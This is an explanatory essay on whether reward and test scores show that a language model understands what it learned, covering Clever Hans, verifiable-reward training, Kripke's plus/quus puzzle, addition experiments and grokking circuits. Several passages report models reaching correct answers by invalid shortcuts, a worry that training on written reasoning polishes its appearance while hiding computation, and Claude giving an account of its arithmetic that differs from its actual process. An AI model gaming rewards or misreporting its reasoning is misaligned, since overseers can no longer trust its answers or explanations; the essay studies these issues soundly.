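# Can reward and penalty show that a language model understands what it has learned?

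## What reward measures and what understanding would require

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers train it with rewards and penalties, which are numbers computed from its output. Training adjusts the program so that outputs with good scores become more likely and outputs with bad scores less likely. Researchers and companies often treat the same kind of score, on an examination or a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), as evidence that the model understands a subject such as arithmetic or law and can use it in new situations. Whether they are right depends on what the score measures and how one defines understanding.

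### Clever Hans

In Berlin in the early 1900s, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, taught a horse called Hans to answer questions by tapping a hoof. Hans appeared to add, read German, tell the time and know the calendar. Von Osten rewarded correct answers with carrots and never used a whip. Several zoologists and horse experts who watched the results said they were convinced.

In *Clever Hans* (1911), the psychologist Oskar Pfungst compared trials in which the questioner knew the right answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. For addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could have known the sum. Pfungst mixed the two kinds of trial so that tiredness or an unfamiliar setting could not account for the difference between them.

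| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number from a card | 98% correct (42 trials) | 8% correct (49 trials) |
| Finding a written word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Pfungst then looked for the source of the answers. When he fitted the horse with large blinders, Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could still see the questioner and 6% of those in which he could not. (Some popular accounts, including Horse Journals' *How Clever Hans Challenged What We Know About Horse Intelligence*, attribute these figures to whether the questioner knew the answer.) Hans was responding to the questioner's head movements. After asking a question, the questioner bent forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached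 the expected number, the questioner unintentionally jerked his head up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could use this cue to get any answer he liked. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20.

So Hans had been given carrots for correct answers, and he had learned a dependable way to produce them that was not arithmetic. Cue-reading is a rival explanation of the score, meaning one that does not involve the understanding being claimed. As long as the questioner knew the answer, arithmetic and cue-reading led to the same taps and the same carrots, so more trials of that kind could not have shown which one Hans was using. Some of Hans's contemporaries preferred another rival explanation, an exceptional memory. Pfungst tested this by having someone tell Hans a number or a weekday while the questioner was away, and Hans gave it back correctly 2 times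 in 10.

### How training scores a language model

The first stage of training is pretraining. The model works through a very large body of text and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or part of a word. After "To be or not to", in an example from Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a trained model might give the highest probability to "be". The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

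penalty = −log p(actual next token | preceding tokens)

With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9, 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. Training produces the base model by changing the weights, the numbers that govern the model's computation, to reduce the average penalty over a corpus that often contains trillions of words.

Developers then train the base model further, on sample conversations, on responses that people have ranked and, for mathematics and programming especially, by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model receives a prompt x, for example a mathematics problem, and generates a response y. A program checks the final answer and returns a reward r(x, y), which is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Training then makes responses like the successful ones more probable. Zhu, Alur and Kang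 (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write the quantity to maximise as an expected value:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)]

Here θ is the model's weights, x is a prompt drawn at random from the training distribution (the prompts used in training, with their frequencies), and y is a response sampled from those the model might give to x. Since r is either 0 or 1, J is the proportion of correct answers. If a model solves a problem in six of eight attempts, its estimated reward on that problem is 0.75.

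Both scores depend on the output alone. The weights affect J only through the responses they make likely, so two models that give the same responses with the same probabilities earn the same reward, however different their internal workings. Often the checker uses only part of the output, so a correct number at the end of a faulty derivation earns the full 1. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) reports this problem on science benchmarks, where models reached correct answers by invalid shortcuts that bypass the reasoning under test. Countermeasures lowered the accuracy of leading models by varying amounts.

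Scoring the model's written reasoning as well would not solve the problem, because the reasoning is also output. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) compares the problem to Clever Hans and says that a system may learn whatever cue earns the reward, so training on written reasoning may improve the visible signs of careful thought while leaving the actual computation as hidden as before.

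None of this shows that a model trained this way lacks understanding. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that, because pretraining minimises prediction error, a language model only predicts tokens and so cannot reason. The training objective shaped the network but does not fully describe what the network came to do. For example, being able to do sums helps a network predict the token that follows an equals sign.

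### What a good score establishes

Suppose a model answers 1,000 fresh questions, picked at random, and gets 900 right. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent observations, limits how far the observed rate p̂ is likely to lie from the true rate p. For n questions and any margin ε,

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 with n = 1,000 gives ε = √(ln 40 / 2,000), or about 0.043. With 95% confidence, the true rate lies within 4.3 percentage points of 90%, between 85.7% and 94.3%. The inequality holds however the model arrives at its answers, so it applies widely but gives no information about the model's method.

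The "true rate" is a rate over the distribution that the questions were drawn from. If we treat Hans's 42 number-reading trials with an informed questioner as random draws, the same inequality puts his long-run success rate above roughly 77%. That bound was sound for informed questioners, but with uninformed ones he answered 8% correctly. An average can also hide a weakness within the distribution. If one type of question makes up 1% of the distribution, about ten of the thousand questions will be of that type, and a model that fails all ten can still score 90%.

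The questions have to be fresh as well. Training picks out weights that do well on the training questions, so the score on those same questions is biased upward, and a model might even earn it by memorisation, that is, by recalling stored examples. Zhu and colleagues worked out how much to subtract. They used the PAC-Bayes approach, a branch of learning theory in which the guarantee weakens as the learned change to the model becomes harder to compress. With m training questions, n responses to each, and an update to the base model that compresses to C bits, the true average reward falls below the measured one by no more than

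(1 + 1/√n) × √[(C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m]

with probability at least 1 − δ. The term C is there because a larger update has more room to fit the particular questions. Some arithmetic with the size of their mathematics set, 456,285 questions, shows how much this matters. At 64 responses per question and 95% confidence, an update of 5,000 bits costs about 7 points. An update of a million bits costs about 98, which leaves almost nothing of the guarantee.

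Zhu and colleagues therefore compressed their updates heavily. For a model with 4 billion parameters, they obtained guaranteed accuracies 9 to 51% above the base model's and within 6 to 11% of the compressed model's measured scores, across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. These results show generalisation, meaning success on cases not seen in training. An update of 5,000 bits could not store the answers to several hundred thousand questions, so such a guarantee rules out memorisation during RLVR, though not answers the base model had already learned in pretraining.

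But the result holds only if the training questions are independent draws from a single distribution, the update is small, and the questions users eventually ask come from the same distribution. Zhu and colleagues name the last condition as a limitation, and add that nobody has yet shown that such compression is achievable in much larger models without loss of reward. To get a guarantee for a different distribution, somebody has to collect questions with known answers from it and measure again. The resulting Hoeffding-type guarantee applies only to that distribution. A score from inside the training distribution does not guarantee out-of-distribution generalisation, which means success on cases from outside that distribution.

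### Abilities, internal models and look-up tables

Even a perfectly measured success rate would not show whether success amounts to understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026), in *Machine understanding*, a review spanning philosophy, psychology and computer science, note that people who cite benchmark results seldom say whether they consider good performance to be understanding or only evidence of it. They illustrate the difference with two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a table of measured distances. EQUATION computes it from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. For three seconds, it gives about 44 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which affects the measured distances. On one test, LOOK-UP is right for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%.

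The table would get a higher reward on that test. But most people would hesitate to say that it understands falling objects better, and the two main accounts of understanding explain this hesitation differently.

On a model-based account, understanding lies in a system's internal representations or algorithms. EQUATION contains an explicit relation between time and distance, whereas LOOK-UP contains only separate entries. Test scores are at most indirect evidence of this difference. On an ability-based account, understanding lies in what a system can do, which can extend beyond the questions on the test. If the systems are asked about a time that is missing from the table, EQUATION still gives a good answer and LOOK-UP fails. Both accounts can therefore favour EQUATION, but the ability-based account does so only after the systems have been tested on a new question.

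Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, give an unusually exact definition of understanding as an ability. They start with a domain of questions, a probability distribution over the questions and a rule that scores each answer from 0 to 1. A system understands the domain if its average score reaches a passing grade, say 0.7, and its probability of giving a "ridiculous" answer (one that scores 0) stays below a very small limit, say 0.001. The domain also includes natural rephrasings of its questions. Random sampling can show with high confidence that a system meets the definition, but establishing the 0.001 limit with 95% confidence takes about 3,000 questions without a single ridiculous answer. Leyton-Brown and Shoham see no use in also looking inside the system. They would accept that it understands if all its behaviour fits that claim.

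Two thought experiments challenge that position. In John Searle's Chinese Room, a person who knows no Chinese is locked in a room and answers messages in Chinese by following a book of instructions. To people outside, the person seems to understand Chinese, but Searle claims the person does not. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by searching a database of all possible exchanges and returning the stored reply. He suggested that it would lack intelligence even though it would pass any test of conversation. Philosophers still disagree about what these cases show. Block's is the bigger problem for using scores as evidence of understanding, because his database already covers every question, so the new question that exposed LOOK-UP would not expose his machine.

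Actual language models are not like Block's machine. Millière and Buckner note that models memorise some passages word for word, but have a limited capacity to do so and also produce text that is not in their training data. They take more seriously the sceptical position that models succeed on cases close to their training examples and become unreliable further away. Experiments can test this position, unlike Block's thought experiment.

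Model-based accounts also have problems. Researchers can train a probe, a small predictor that reads a given quantity from a network's internal activity, but a successful probe shows only that the information is present. The network may not use it. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the internal activity and observing the effect. Millière and Buckner cite work in which researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's internal activity and found that it became worse at matching verbs to subjects, as in "The keys to the cabinet are". Use also matters for the philosophical question. Chen and colleagues observe that one would hesitate to credit somebody with understanding Newton's law of gravitation if they often misapplied it, even if their brain encoded the law.

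Some philosophers add further requirements for understanding, such as the right causal history or conscious experience. These bear on whether a machine could ever understand as people do, but a performance test is poorly suited to showing whether a machine meets them.

### Having an ability and displaying it

An animal or a model can also have an ability without displaying it on a particular occasion, or give correct answers without having the ability. Hans gave correct sums when his questioner knew the answer, though he couldn't add. Ananya describes a similar control on a language model called RoBERTa in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*. RoBERTa had scored more than 80% in some cases on a test of common sense, in which it had to say which of two things a pronoun referred to. Yanai Elazar and colleagues altered the sentences until they were nonsense,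 so that common sense could no longer help. Guessing would give 50%, but RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, which means that word associations were helping it answer.

Failure can mislead in the same way, because a model may fail a test for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports a dispute over puzzles that language models had apparently failed to solve. A critic argued that limits on output length had affected the models' answers to the Tower of Hanoi, and that the test had counted it as a failure when models did not solve river-crossing puzzles that had no solution.

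An ability also covers cases that nobody has tested, so crediting a system with one always goes beyond the evidence of its answers. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with EQUATION. After EQUATION has predicted well for objects falling in a vacuum, one might say that it understands falling objects in general, or only medium-sized objects falling in a vacuum. Its answers so far fit both descriptions, because any finite set of answers fits many different rules. One would have to test it on an object falling through air to tell the two descriptions apart.

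## Addition: correct answers and the rule behind them

EQUATION's correct predictions fitted two descriptions of what it understood. Addition makes the same problem more acute, because everyone agrees on the rule but it has too many cases to test them all.

### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke presented a puzzle about following rules. Imagine somebody who has done many sums, but never with a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic then asks how they know that 125 is the answer that fits what they have always meant by "plus". Perhaps they meant a different function, which Kripke called quus:

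x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Addition and quus give the same answer for every sum this person has ever done. But if the person meant quus, the answer to the new question is 5.

Kripke accepted that 68 + 57 is 125. He asked which fact about the person makes their word "plus" refer to addition rather than quus. Their past answers cannot be that fact, because they fit both functions. They also fit infinitely many others, since we can raise the threshold above 57 and replace the 5 with anything else.

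*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) applies the puzzle to language models, with the training data in place of the person's past sums. Good results on those data, or on any finite set of new cases, do not by themselves show that the model has learned the rule for the remaining cases.

### Two policies with the same reward

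There is a version of the argument about training that does not depend on what anybody meant. Call a model's probabilities for every response to every prompt its policy, π. The expected reward J from the previous section can then be written out as a sum:

J(π) = Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ π(y | x) r(x, y)

Here D(x) is the probability that prompt x comes up in training. If a prompt never comes up, D(x) is 0 and its term adds nothing to J. Two policies that agree on every training prompt therefore have the same J, even if they differ on other prompts.

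Suppose the training prompts are the 3,249 sums of two numbers from 0 to 56. A policy that always adds and a policy that always follows quus both earn a reward of 1 on every prompt, so J is 1 for both. Training for longer on these prompts or increasing the reward would not separate them. The pretraining penalty has the same limitation, since it is an average over text in the corpus. The argument also applies to agents that learn a different goal from the intended one, as long as both goals lead to the same actions throughout training.

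A held-out test can distinguish two policies only if it includes a prompt they answer differently. The question 68 + 57 would distinguish addition from quus, but not from a variant that first differs from addition at one million. A thousand questions drawn at random from the test distribution will almost certainly detect a rule that is wrong on a tenth of that distribution, but will not detect a rule that differs from addition only outside it.

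This conclusion applies only to reward. What a network learns also depends on its architecture, its initial weights and the procedure that updates them, and these might make it far more likely to learn plus than quus, even though both would score the same.

### Dispositions, simplicity and shared practice

Philosophers have offered several replies to Kripke, and each has a counterpart for language models. One reply is that a person who means plus was already disposed to answer 125 before anybody asked for 68 + 57. A trained model fits this description well, because its weights fix the probability of each response whether or not anybody types the question. Barman and colleagues object that this still leaves open how anybody knows the disposition is to add rather than to follow quus.

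We can find out what a model would answer by typing in the sum, but only for finitely many sums. Mistakes are also a problem for the reply. If a model regularly drops a carry in long sums, doing so is one of its dispositions too. Taken at face value, the account then implies that the model is correctly following some other rule, but we want to be able to say that it is adding badly.

Another reply is that learners prefer simple rules, and quus needs an extra clause. This is a weak answer to Kripke, because it explains why somebody would end up with plus but not what makes plus the correct reading of their past use. It is a much stronger answer to the argument about training, which left open what else besides reward might lead a learner to one rule rather than the other. Barman and colleagues ask where in the model such a preference would come from. They accept a proof that transformers, the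 type of network behind most language models, can in principle carry out any computable procedure. But the proof is about what somebody could program into a transformer, and doesn't show that a transformer will learn the procedure from examples.

A more technical reply comes from the theory of learning in the limit, which studies learners who see more and more data. Such a learner can handle the claim "all the numbers are positive" by accepting it until a counterexample appears, then rejecting it permanently. Barman and colleagues object that this reply assumes "positive" keeps the same meaning as the list grows, which is what Kripke's sceptic disputes.

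Kripke's solution was that a community corrects its members, and an answer is right if it survives this correction. On that view, the sceptic is right that no fact inside the person settles which rule they are following. Barman and colleagues note that speakers remain subject to such correction, whereas a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, a fixed record of past judgements. They add that the community's practice determines which answers are correct but not what ability produces them.

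For a model, then, shared practice settles that 125 is the right answer. Barman and colleagues tested whether a model keeps giving correct answers as the numbers get larger.

### Adding longer numbers than in training

Their main experiment varied the length of the numbers but kept the rule the same. They trained six existing language models, ranging from roughly 125 million to 7 billion parameters, on 50,000 addition problems each. The maximum length of the training numbers, n, ranged from 6 digits for the smallest models to 30 for the largest. They then tested each model on 2,000 problems at trained lengths, 2,000 with numbers one or two digits longer than n, and 2,000 with numbers three or four digits longer than n. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right.

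With ordinary training on text, accuracy collapsed on numbers just longer than those in training. Barman and colleagues then tried several ways to help the models with the structure of numbers. In the column method, an encoder turned each number into a single internal vector, and a separate decoder produced the answer digit by digit, starting with the units. The auxiliary method added numerical information to the ordinary text and trained the models on extra targets, such as the carries. An "abacus" method labelled each digit with its column.

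| Model | Longest numbers in training | Method | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | Plain text | 94.7% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| | | Column | 99.3% | 59.3% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Plain text | 94.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| | | Auxiliary | 97.7% | 26.7% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Plain text | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
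| | | Auxiliary | 98.5% | 73.4% | 10.4% |
| | | Abacus | 91.8% | 72.9% | 34.2% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Plain text | 98.6% | 13.6% | 2.3% |
| | | Auxiliary | 99.1% | 33.6% | 8.2% |

The two methods for Qwen3-0.6B that added structure show the equal-reward problem in practice. The auxiliary version was more accurate than the abacus version on sums of the trained lengths (98.5% against 91.8%), so it would have ranked higher in a test limited to those lengths. On the longest sums, however, the abacus version was more than three times as accurate.

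Barman and colleagues also tried giving a model the procedure, using a different task in which it had to say whether all the numbers in a list were positive. They told Llama-3.1-70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, to assume the statement was true, scan from left to right and switch to "false" at the first counterexample. This helped with short and moderately long lists, but accuracy still collapsed on long ones. Small models trained from scratch to write out each step of the scan handled longer lists than models trained only on the answers, but their accuracy also collapsed when the lists grew longer still.

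The models in these experiments are much smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and Barman and colleagues say that stronger positional methods, supervision of intermediate steps or the use of tools may further extend the range of sums that models can do. They think such gains would support their argument, since each method adds something that the examples alone did not supply. That is a fair reading, but it makes the argument hard to refute by experiment, because failure on long sums would be taken to show that a model lacks the rule, while success with help would be attributed to the help.

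### A missing rule or faulty execution

A person who knows how to add can still get a 34-digit sum wrong, so the collapse could mean either that the models lacked the rule or that they had it and could not carry it out. Barman and colleagues argue that the models lacked the rule, because limits of memory or precision should make performance decline gradually, and the models' performance dropped suddenly.

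Some arithmetic supports them on one point, that occasional slips cannot explain Lucie-7B's failures on the longest sums. Suppose the model adds each column correctly with a fixed probability and its slips are independent. Its 98.6% accuracy at trained lengths then implies a success rate of about 99.9% per column, even if the numbers averaged only 15 digits. At that rate it should get about 97% of 34-digit sums right, but with plain text it got 2.3% of the longest sums right.

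A systematic fault might explain the plain model's failure on the longest sums. To add two numbers written as text, a model has to work out which digits share a column, and training never required it to do so for a 31st column. In the abacus model, adding column labels raised accuracy on the longest sums from 0 to 34%, although the labels contain no information about carrying or about the sums of digits. This suggests that at least part of the difficulty lay in lining up the digits. But the labels were present during training too, so the abacus model may have learned a better procedure. We therefore cannot conclude that the plain model had learned the same procedure and failed only at lining up the digits.

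Looking at internal activity did not settle the question either. Barman and colleagues trained probes to read the last digit of a sum from Llama-3.2-1B's internal activity just before it answered. After plain training, the probe was right 12.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. After auxiliary training, it was right 84.8% of the time, but the model's accuracy still fell sharply on longer numbers. So the model can represent the last digit internally and still get the whole sum wrong. Barman and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not fully separate the ability to represent long numbers from the ability to add them.

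They got closer to an answer by giving models a written rule for addition and asking to see every step. The rule is a version of the school method:

1. Add the last digits of the two numbers and the carry.
2. Write the resulting digit at the front of the answer, and keep the new carry.
3. Remove the last digit from each number and start again, until no digits are left.

Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, added five-digit numbers correctly 90% of the time and 35-digit numbers 39% of the time. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers came with correct written steps. Across 1,000 problems of various lengths, it removed the last digits correctly more than 99.9% of the time but got the new carry right only 49.4% of the time, about as often as if it had always written the same carry. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote steps that lead to 100,000 and then gave the correct answer, 96,460.

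So Qwen3-32B executed the written rule badly and reached most of its correct sums some other way. A correct sum was therefore poor evidence that it had applied the rule, and mistakes in its written steps were equally poor evidence that it could not add. Barman and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning mode, which might have changed both results.

### Forming a function and applying it

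If a finite set of answers cannot establish a rule, one could ask the model to state the rule and then use it. Barman and colleagues did this with 214 pairs of word problems, based on a collection of school mathematics questions called GSM8K. In one, Janet produces 16 eggs a day. She eats 3, uses 4 for baking and sells the rest for $2 each. The researchers named the four quantities a, b, c and d and asked for a formula for her income. The correct one is

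f(a, b, c, d) = (a − b − c) × d

They then gave the model its own formula and asked it to solve a problem with the same structure but a different story. In the new problem, a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53 of them, and sells the rest for $17 each, so the answer is (347 − 89 − 53) × 17 = $3,485. For comparison, they had each model solve the new problem directly.

Two versions of the model Qwen3 did almost equally well when they solved the problems directly. The version with 32 billion parameters got 91.6% right and the one with 8 billion got 90.2%. When they had to form the formula and apply it, the larger model scored 86.9% and the smaller one 72.0%, a difference of about 15 points.

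Part of such a difference can come from the model's unfamiliarity with the format. In a simpler test of 190 addition and subtraction problems, Qwen3-8B gave the correct number 90.0% of the time and the correct formula 64.7% of the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, it gave the correct formula 76.3% of the time. Several of the smallest models did better on formulas than on numbers when given examples.

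The word problems also help answer the question about execution. Barman and colleagues repeated the test with very large quantities, of up to 13 digits, but kept the stories from which the models derived their formulas. In the 191 cases where Qwen3-32B found the correct formula, it reached the correct answer 181 times with the original quantities and only 90 times with the large ones. Llama-3.1-70B still found more than 85% of the formulas, but its accuracy in applying them fell from 59.3% to 2.3%.

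Here the models stated the right relationship but could not compute it for every input, so "missing rule" is the wrong description of at least this failure. The researchers chose the variables, which made the relationship easier to identify than it would be in practice. Some of the original questions may also have been in the models' pretraining data.

### Late generalisation in small networks

Researchers can also work out how very small networks compute their answers. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables of arithmetic modulo 97, using some of the cells for training and the rest for testing. In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap around after reaching the modulus, as hours do on a clock, so 90 + 10 = 3 modulo 97. The networks received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 12 comes after 11, so they had to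 learn everything about the numbers from the equations they appeared in.

Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the division table. It answered the training questions almost perfectly within 1,000 updates, but it showed very little sign of generalising until about 100,000 and came close to a perfect score on the held-out half only after nearly a million. They called this late generalisation "grokking".

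The networks failed to generalise on some other tables. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, they memorised the training examples but did not generalise within the training budget, even when they saw 95% of the cells. A network that had learned division and one that had memorised this table could both have perfect training scores, and only their scores on the held-out cells would distinguish them.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) investigated what changes inside a network when this happens. They trained a single-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The full addition table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 cells, and they used 30% of them, or about 3,830, for training. The network could have put any number from 0 to 112 in each of the other 8,939 cells without changing its training score. More than 10^18,000 completed tables would therefore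 earn the same reward, and only one of them is the addition table. After around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training examples), the network's answers matched that table almost exactly.

### How the network adds

By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network turns each number into a position on a circle. Counting from 0 to 113 goes around the circle a whole number of times, k, and ends at the starting point, so numbers wrap around at 113 automatically. The network represents a number a by the cosine and sine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is called the frequency.

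Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. The network does this with two standard identities from trigonometry, which require only multiplication and addition:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

Finally, the network gives a score to every possible answer c, based on

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

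A cosine has its largest value, 1, when the angle is a whole number of turns. That happens when c equals a + b modulo 113, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

Take 55 + 71, which is 126, or 13 modulo 113. With k = 1, each step on the circle is about 3.19 degrees. The number 55 lies at 175.2 degrees, with a cosine of −0.997 and a sine of 0.083. The number 71 lies at 226.2 degrees, with a cosine of −0.692 and a sine of −0.722. The first identity gives

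(−0.997 × −0.692) − (0.083 × −0.722) = 0.750

and 0.750 is the cosine of 41.4 degrees, which is where 13 lies.

With one circle, the margin would be very narrow: the correct answer, 13, would score 1, and its neighbour 14 would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five frequencies, k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds up the results. The correct answer scores 1 on all five circles, so if they count equally, 13 scores 5 in total and 14 scores about −2.

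### Evidence that the network uses this method

A network may contain sines and cosines without relying on them, just as a probe may find information that a network does not use. Nanda and colleagues therefore tested their account by removing parts of the computation. When they removed the five frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they kept the five and removed everything else from the output, its average penalty fell by 70%, so the rest had been slightly harmful noise. Accuracy did not change when they replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main processing layer with values calculated from their formulas.

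The same technique revealed what had happened during training. At various points, the researchers deleted the five frequencies and measured performance on the training questions. A network that has memorised its answers should hardly suffer from this, while a network that relies on the circuit should suffer a great deal. They found three phases:

| Epochs | What changed inside the network | Training questions | Held-out questions |
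|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | It memorised the examples | Became correct | Mostly wrong |
| 1,400–9,400 | The trigonometric circuit formed | Stayed correct | Mostly wrong |
| 9,400–14,000 | The memorised answers disappeared | Stayed correct | Became correct |

For about 8,000 epochs, the network was building a general method for addition while its scores on both the training and the held-out questions stayed flat. The training score could not rise because the network was already getting those questions right, and the held-out score did not rise until the memorised answers stopped interfering. Anyone judging the network by its answers at epoch 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised the training answers.

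Weight decay drove the change. It shrinks every weight a little at each update, so weights stay large only if training keeps reinforcing them. The circuit solves the task with smaller weights than a store of memorised answers. Weight decay can therefore favour one network over another when both give the same answers to every training question, which reward cannot do. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks in this experiment did not grok.

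This is good evidence for the reply that learners prefer simple rules, at least as an account of training. The preference need not come from weight decay, since Power and colleagues saw late generalisation on division without it. It also isn't limited to neural networks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found the same delay in simpler statistical methods such as linear regression. They suggest that it may be possible wherever both error and complexity guide the search for solutions. Researchers can also build a preference into the design of the network, and *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) describes an attempt to do so by removing the freedom a network would need to memorise.

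A model can learn the rule without the long delay. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data, performance on training and held-out questions improved together. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) eliminated the delay on arithmetic tasks and produced it on tasks with images, language and molecules.

### What a complete test leaves open

Modular addition has an advantage over almost every other test in this field because there are only 12,769 possible questions, and Nanda and colleagues tested every one that they had not used for training. Their test would have detected a quus-like rule, since there are no larger numbers on which it could depart from addition. Ordinary addition and language have no such limit on the number of possible questions.

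Even a test of every answer does not show how the network finds them. A look-up table with 12,769 entries would give the same answers as the circuit, much as Block's imaginary machine would pass any test of conversation. But the network gave the right answers for thousands of cells it had never seen, and the researchers could make it fail by removing five frequencies. Both facts are evidence against a table.

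*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews earlier findings that networks trained with different settings can learn qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition, and that some types of network use many more frequencies than others. Correct answers alone therefore don't show how a network adds.

The network's answers also leave open, in a sense, whether it is adding at all. Power and colleagues point out that, when numbers are arbitrary symbols, addition modulo 96 and multiplication of the non-zero numbers modulo 97 are the same task with the symbols renamed. A smaller modulus shows why. Modulo 7, every non-zero number is a power of 3, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5, and 12 is indeed 5 modulo 7. Whether such a network adds or multiplies therefore depends on which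 numbers people use its symbols to stand for. This lends some support to Kripke's sceptic, although here two communities of users could each say what the symbols mean and check the answers accordingly.

Researchers who looked inside networks trained on multiplication were misled for the same reason. They applied the mathematical tool that had revealed the circles for addition and found a dense jumble of frequencies, which suggested that the networks used a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the jumble to the tool. A version of the tool suited to multiplication produces a sparse pattern and shows that the network converts multiplication into addition by working with exponents. Researchers who find no circuit may therefore have analyzed the network in the wrong mathematical terms.

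### Addition in large language models

Large language models, which were not trained on a single table, do arithmetic less tidily. Research that Barman and colleagues review suggests that these models often represent a number partly by its remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 or 100. The remainder after division by 10 is the last digit. These remainders are again positions on circles, and Sheridan Feucht and colleagues reported in 2026 that a Llama model uses base-10 addition even to reason about concepts that repeat in cycles. But Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules spread over different neurons, rather than one general algorithm.

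In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic examined how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers such as 36 and 59. They found two processes running in parallel. One estimates the size of the sum, and the other works out the last digit exactly, since 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The two results are enough to determine the answer. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

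When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens. This method is correct, but it does not match the process the researchers had traced. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, and learned to do arithmetic separately, by whatever means produced the right next token.

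Claude's explanation and the steps Qwen3-32B wrote thus have the same weakness as evidence, because a model can describe the right rule without having used it. Unlike the circuit for addition modulo 113, Claude's method would also need something more to add long numbers, since the sum's rough size and last digit do not determine the digits in between.

### Whether a circuit is evidence of understanding

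Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that circuits like the one for modular addition justify saying that a model understands. They start from the common philosophical idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. Somebody might know many facts without seeing what unites them. They call a grasp of the rule behind a range of facts "principled understanding". They say this appears in a model when it stops relying on stored cases and uses a compact procedure that produces the correct answer for the whole class of problems.

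The network that Nanda and colleagues studied fits this description closely. It began by storing separate facts, such as 55 + 71 = 13, and replaced them with a procedure that covers every case. Beckmann and Queloz argue that the circuit meets, in functional terms, the main conditions philosophers have set for explanatory understanding. The trigonometric identities it uses are true, and they bring many facts under one principle, so the network can store less. The network can also handle new cases, as one expects of somebody who has grasped a principle.

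This model-based account also includes an ability, which makes it stronger than an appeal to internal structure alone. Its weakness is that the network can do little with its principle. It cannot add modulo 12, state the rule or recognise a word problem that calls for it. Beckmann and Queloz partly concede this. They call such understanding "crystallized" because the circuit is frozen when training ends, and they treat the ability to find a new principle on the spot as a separate question. They also say that large models contain such circuits alongside memorised fragments and shallow shortcuts. A large model's answer could therefore come from any of these, and finding a circuit for one task is little evidence of how the model handles another.

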